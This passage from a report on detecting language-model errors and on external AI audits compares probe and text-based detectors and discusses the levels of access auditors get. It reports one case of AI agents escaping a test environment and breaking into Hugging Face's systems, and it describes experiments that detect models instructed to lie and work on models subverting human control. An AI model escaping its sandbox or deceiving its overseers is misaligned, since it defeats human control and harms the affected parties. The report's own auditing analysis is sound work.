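| HaluEval (general questions) | Yes | 0.98 |
| Legal cases | Yes | 0.89 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | Yes | 0.71 |
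| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Yes | 0.69 |
| RAGTruth and HaluBench | No | About 0.50 |

The shared-word baseline is nearly perfect only on HaluEval, but its moderate scores on the other corpora don't rule out flaws in them. On MedHallu, one method that compares activations for paired answers had an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.71 for the baseline. Hussain and Kantarcioglu still attribute the perfect score to how the test was built. GPT-4 wrote the hallucinated answers with the correct ones in view, so the activations could differ in ways that a count of shared words misses.

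*OpenHalDet* then tested 22 detection methods on the two remaining corpora. On HaluBench, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe had an AUROC of 0.911 with Llama 3.3 70B, while the methods that use no correctness labels were near chance. One of these was MIND, which normally trains on labels derived from the model's own uncertainty. When *OpenHalDet* trained MIND on correctness labels instead, it was one of the two best methods on three of the four models. The datasets differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it supports the view that labels account for much of the probes' advantage.

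Hussain and Kantarcioglu also designed a probe, DRIFT. It takes activations from four layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the network, averages each layer's activations over the answer's tokens, and computes the difference between each of the six pairs of layers. These differences, along with two summary numbers for each pair, are the inputs to a logistic regression. The researchers' rationale is that the change between layers may reveal an error that a single layer doesn't.

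DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.915 on HaluBench, 0.004 more than the older probe. With only about 100 test answers, a difference that small doesn't show that DRIFT is more accurate. DRIFT also took 1.2 seconds per answer, compared with 0.11 seconds for the older probe. After testing a simpler version that read the upper layers without subtracting them, the researchers concluded that the choice of layers matters most. Their results therefore mainly confirm that a plain probe on the upper layers works, this time on a test that doesn't contain the answer.

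On RAGTruth, every method Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, and they call the corpus unsolved for detectors that read activations. That conclusion looks too strong, because Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on the same corpus with probes on a reader model, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached 0.70 to 0.78 in *OpenHalDet*. The gap most likely comes from the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, while Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090. DRIFT reads 49,164 numbers per answer on Llama 3.3 70B, so it could easily memorize 400 training examples.

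*OpenHalDet* also draws on HaluEval and TruthfulQA, but answers in the prompt shouldn't be a problem there, because each model wrote its own answer and the references went to the grader.

### Users who see only text

Most of these comparisons used small open models. *OpenHalDet* also reports results for Llama 3.3 70B on seven of its datasets, and there the methods available to text-only users rank in a different order. The table averages the AUROCs over those seven datasets, five on question answering and two on programming.

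| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 68.5 | 70.7 |
| Best text comparison of five samples | 73.7 | 67.2 |

On the small model, comparing samples scored five points higher than asking for a number, but on the large one, asking scored more than three points higher and needed no extra answers. A probe still did better, with MIND scoring 79.6 on the 70B model against 74.0 for P(True). These results come from one pair of models and may not be a trend, but they suggest that ten samples may not beat a stated percentage on a strong closed model.

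In June 2026, Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods on four models and four dataset settings in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, the widest comparison for customers who see only a model's text. No method was best under all conditions. Methods that combine several kinds of signal did well under most conditions, as did methods that make the model weigh several candidate answers against each other.

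One way to do this is to extend the several-guess format that Tian and colleagues tested. The model adds "none of the above" to its list of candidates, and the probabilities must add up to 1. For the birthday question, a model might give 3 July 10%, 15 June 8% and "none of the above" 82%. This takes only one reply, and Wang and Zhang place it in their lowest bracket for compute, below most sampling methods.

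The best approach also depended on the question format. When the possible answers were known in advance, as in a multiple-choice test, methods that used all of them had the clearer advantage. On open questions, combining the confidences stated across several samples generally worked well.

A customer who already pays for samples can try that combination at almost no extra cost. In the support workload, adding a stated confidence to all ten samples adds less than a cent to a check that costs 88 cents. The customer can then weight each sample's vote by its confidence. If six samples give 3 July at 60% confidence and four give 15 June at 90%, each date totals 3.6. A plain count would pick 3 July, but the weighted vote is a tie, which is a good reason to send the question to a person.

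## What external auditors can use

An external auditor can use an error signal to check whether customers would have had any warning of a model's wrong answers. The auditor usually has an answer key, so the signal isn't needed to find those answers in a test. Suppose a model gets 100 of 5,000 questions wrong and states a confidence below 80% in 60 of those cases. The other 40 are silent errors, which a customer who checks only answers below 80% confidence would accept. An auditor may also want to test a developer's claim that its internal detector catches most errors.

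### What an audit requires of a signal

A customer can choose a new threshold when a model changes, but an auditor's report describes one version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that independent replication depends on continued access to the same model after the developer moves on to a newer one. The settings around the model need to stay fixed along with its weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list system prompts, output filters and the routing of questions between models among the settings that can change a system's behavior while the weights stay the same. In an error audit that uses repeated sampling, even a new default temperature would matter, because it changes how much the samples disagree.

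Auditors also need many questions, because strong models make few errors. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, 5,000 questions yield about 100 wrong answers. If the signal flags 60 of those, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. With the token counts of the support workload, 5,000 answers from Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $440, or $4,800 with ten more samples of each. Grading the original 5,000 answers by hand at three minutes each costs about $7,500.

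Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on a commercial API may prevent statistically significant results. Whether they do depends on the test. Running 5,000 support questions with ten extra samples each takes under four hours at the lowest usage tier for GPT-6 Astra, but tests in which a software agent works on each task for hours use far more tokens.

The questions must also be new to the model. If the true error rate is 10%, but the model trained on 30% of the test questions and gets all of those right, the audit will report 7%. The model will probably be confident on the leaked questions too, which makes its stated confidence look more reliable than it is. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's behavior on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

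Every question sent through an API reaches the developer's servers, so an auditor can't count on using it again. Publishing the questions lets others check the results but also gives the questions to the developer. A partial solution is to publish the method and a sample of the questions and give the rest to a second auditor.

### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model and reading its output isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and black-box tests have proved unreliable for finding hidden triggers and new ways around safeguards. Auditors who see only text also can't study the parts of a system separately, for example by testing the model without its output filter. And while queries can reveal failures, no finite number of them can prove that a model has none.

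Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views, to show what access to activations adds. An auditor with only text access can judge whether sample replies look sycophantic. An auditor with activations can also train a classifier on them to predict whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably isn't using that information, which is stronger evidence against sycophancy than a set of harmless replies. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

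The same reasoning is riskier for errors. If a probe fails because it had too few training examples, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model has no internal information about its mistakes. Too few training examples probably explain why Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detectors failed on RAGTruth, where Rathmayr and colleagues' probes worked well.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access. Seeing the training data, the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights does not show how the released model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Auditors who can query the released model can observe its behavior directly, including on inputs that no customer has sent yet. The same test also works on models with different designs and keeps working when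 a developer changes the design.

The more access an auditor has, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system. The developer could lose its competitive advantage, or an attacker could find weaknesses more easily. Casper and colleagues think technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to a level that companies already accept. They note that developers regularly hire competitors' researchers, who bring what they know with them.

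The two positions are closer than they appear from the titles. Text access can be both necessary and insufficient, and Cen and Alur concede that auditors often need other information too, such as log probabilities. The remaining dispute is over how much more a developer should have to provide.

### What an auditor with text alone would miss

An auditor counting silent errors needs the signals that customers have. For customers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, those are mainly stated confidence and agreement between samples, so access to activations wouldn't make the count more accurate. Dai and Wang, for example, found many wrong answers to which Gemini 3.1 Pro had given a confidence of 100. An auditor with text access and an answer key can find every such error in a test and report that the stated confidence gave no warning.

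An auditor who has only text and logprobs can't tell whether the developer could have given a warning about an error. In *OpenHalDet*, a simple probe detected errors better than any method based on text or logprobs on all four small models. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer is ignoring a useful warning therefore needs the model's activations, or at least the scores of a probe that reads them.

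Auditors also can't tell from the output text where an error arose. A wrong answer about a refund policy could come from the model, from an outdated document that the system retrieved, or from a filter that altered the reply. To fix the error, the developer needs to know which of these caused it.

Rare errors are harder to rule out. If an auditor asks 5,000 questions about drug doses and finds no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 600 in a million. Casper and colleagues are right that more queries of the same kind will never bring this upper limit to zero. Current error probes don't solve the problem either, because they can fail badly on kinds of question that were missing from their training data, as Yang and colleagues found.

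Logprobs also let auditors measure an error rate with fewer questions. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use them to estimate performance directly instead of inferring it from samples. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering half the multiple-choice questions correctly and a 50% chance on the other half. Sampling one answer per question gives a 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.21. The logprob of the correct letter gives the probability, 0.9 or 0.5, and the variance falls to 0.04, so the auditor needs about a fifth as many questions for the same precision. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first, since a logprob taken after reasoning depends on the one chain of reasoning the model sampled.

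### Proposed levels of access

In January 2026, two groups proposed standard levels to help companies and evaluators be clearer about what access an evaluation involved. Charnock and colleagues define three *access levels*, AL1 to AL3, which cover both access to the model and information about it, such as its training data and the developer's test results. Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rank how confident an auditor can be in the findings.

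Both groups classify signals differently from this report. Charnock and colleagues count observing activations as gray-box access and reserve white-box access for auditors who can also change them. The table shows which error signals auditors could use at each access level.

| Level | Access to the model | Error signals |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, possibly with the full reasoning | Stated confidence, sampling |
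| AL2 | Adds sampling control, logprobs and some activations | Adds first-token confidence, P(True), probes |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients | The same, plus experiments that alter activations |
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and logits | Stated confidence, sampling, logprob signals |
| AAL-2 | Gray-box access to key systems | Adds probes, if the access includes activations |
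| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | All of these |

AAL-4 adds continuous verification meant to detect deliberate deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and want the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Even AAL-1 would give an auditor logits, which customers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 don't get.

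A December 2025 survey found that most third-party evaluators had only black-box access through an API, and many had no more access than ordinary users. A few government institutes had tried deeper access, such as reading a model's reasoning, but gray-box and white-box access remained "highly limited".

Developers have a security reason for holding back logprobs as well as activations. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that an outsider can use logprobs to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the length of its activation vectors. Controlled interfaces, non-disclosure agreements or having evaluators work on site can reduce this risk.

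Short deadlines can limit auditors as much as restricted access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sampling fits easily into that time because it can run overnight, but a week is very little time to collect human labels for a probe. At three minutes per answer, one grader would need 150 hours, or nearly 19 working days, to label 3,000 answers. An auditor with a week would need four graders or a task that software can grade.

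### Trading access for data and compute

If a developer refuses access to activations, an auditor might ask for more queries instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured when extra queries can make up for missing access. They trained small neural networks to do three audit tasks and varied how much access each network had to the audited model, how many queries it was trained on, and how many parameters it had. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for combinations that performed equally well.

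The fairness task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers built for the purpose. More queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest networks, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The auditor can estimate this gap from the classifier's outputs, so they mainly need enough outputs. An error rate is also an average over outputs, so the result probably applies to counting wrong answers too.

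The lie-detection task is closer to catching individual errors. Goyal and colleagues used replies from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The network received the question and reply and, at higher access levels, a summary of the logprobs and the activations at up to six depths. The table gives the average AUROC, with the first entry calculated from the gain the researchers report.

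| What the network could see | 100 labeled replies | 3,000 labeled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with or without logprobs | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, logprobs and one layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Activations from the layer closest to the output, combined with 100 replies, did slightly better than 3,000 replies without activations. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor who can get that one layer has little reason to negotiate for the rest. A network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

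With only the reply's text, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model and 0.08 for Gemma. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the missing activations.

These figures probably overstate what activations would add to error detection. The text-only network received little more than word counts, whereas an auditor could run a reader model over the same text. The activations may also have reflected the instruction to lie, which the text-only network didn't receive directly and which is absent when a model makes an honest mistake. *OpenHalDet*'s probe had a much smaller lead over methods without activations, although the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

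Goyal and colleagues then tested the networks on lies they hadn't trained on, such as a model claiming not to know something when a user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the two models they report on one type of lie, where the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the AUROC fell to about chance. Extra training data lowered the scores on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when the network could see activations. A likely reason is that the network learned details specific to the training lies. An auditor who trains an error probe on trivia and applies it to medical questions should expect a similar problem.

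### Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines

An auditor can use a model's activations without receiving them, by running code on the model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box* access. In one version, the developer first gives the auditor a mock model to inspect freely while writing and debugging the code.

An error probe would take two rounds. In the first, the developer runs the auditor's questions through the real model and returns the answers for the auditor to grade. In the second, the auditor submits the grades with code that trains a probe on some of the answers, tests it on the others, and returns the scores. The auditor can grade at any speed without occupying the developer's machines.

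The developer has to limit what an auditor's code can return. If each activation vector has 8,192 numbers, an auditor who can submit 8,192 probes could use each one to read a different number and recover the whole vector. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of activations and weights would let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, so they suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. For an error audit, one rounded score per answer is usually enough.

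The auditor, in turn, has to take several things on trust.

| What the developer could do | What the auditor can do about it |
|---|---|
| Run a different model from the one customers get | Compare its answers with the public API's |
| Return scores that belong to other answers | Submit some questions twice and check that the scores match |
| Leave out unfavorable results | Fix the list of questions and the number of results in advance |
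| Train the next model on the questions | Use new questions in the next audit |

Brundage and colleagues recommend comparing models statistically with what they call model signatures. Suppose the audited model gives a certain answer in 40 of 100 replies and the public one gives it in 70. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the two are different models or run with different settings. The test needs a question on which the answers vary, and the same system prompt and sampling settings for both models.

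Goyal and colleagues' remaining task shows why false responses are hard to catch from outputs alone. They trained 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers and imagined a developer who answers a query with the classifier's response to a different, similar input. An auditor who saw only the prediction detected the swap no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), however much data they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier brought little further gain.

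Their detector trained on about a thousand classifiers with known honest and false responses, which an auditor of a single closed model wouldn't have. But a language model's reply contains far more information than a yes or no, so a reply to the wrong question would usually be obvious. A developer who wanted to mislead an auditor would more likely alter the probe's scores, which look plausible whatever their values. Goyal and colleagues suggest that faking many layers of activations consistently is harder than changing an output. This is a reason to let the auditor see some raw activations for a few randomly chosen answers, even if scores are enough for the rest.

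Auditors can avoid some of this by working at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. An auditor who runs the code in person can see which model it loads. *Secure enclaves*, protected hardware on which each side can use the other's material without seeing it, may eventually serve the same purpose remotely. Charnock and colleagues say such tools first need to become more efficient on large computations.

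### Pledges and laws

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like" access. That access may not include reading activations, because a company's employees don't all have the same permissions.

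In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, depending on the assessment. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), but not activations or logprobs. An auditor who can run code on a checkpoint can compute both, but one who can only send it questions has text access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints.

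Goodfire appears to have the deepest access to activations, since its task is to analyze model internals during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms that also give Apollo tools and compute. He welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six technology companies signed in late September, is less specific. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes its pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is one page long and doesn't specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A company could meet this pledge by giving an evaluator ordinary API access.

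The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the code, signatories should also give evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, though they expect the standards to change over time. If they are right, a company could meet the lowest standard with text access alone.

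American law currently offers auditors little. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so ordinary wrong answers don't qualify. The proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would create audit requirements for frontier developers. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit. For counting errors, a guaranteed number of queries to a fixed version of the model would be more useful than a right to inspect its weights.

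### Access that evaluators have actually had

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that OpenAI found the Claude 4 models generally aware of their uncertainty and inclined to avoid inaccurate statements. Evaluators can reach such a finding using only the models' replies to questions. The two companies are competitors, though, and each had access only to models the other had already released.

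Outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident got more documents but less access to the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's software agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Their access fell below the minimum that Cen and Alur set out, although they were reconstructing a past event and mostly needed records. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

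*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an agreement under which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo may also publicly describe the limits it worked under, which helps readers judge how much weight to give a negative result.

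The NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

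The assessments that OpenAI announced in November deal mainly with alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and with the systems that monitor it. None is about factual errors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. An error audit is mainly concerned with the released version, because customers receive only that one. Someone who wants to know how often GPT-6 Astra misleads its users can start with the public API and doesn't need OpenAI's permission to work on site.

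An auditor with internal access to a model may not be free to publish everything. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic responded that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Publishing a probe's AUROC would disclose little about how a model works, so a developer has little reason to remove it. The layer the probe reads and the length of that layer's activation vectors are more sensitive, but other researchers with access would need them to repeat the test.
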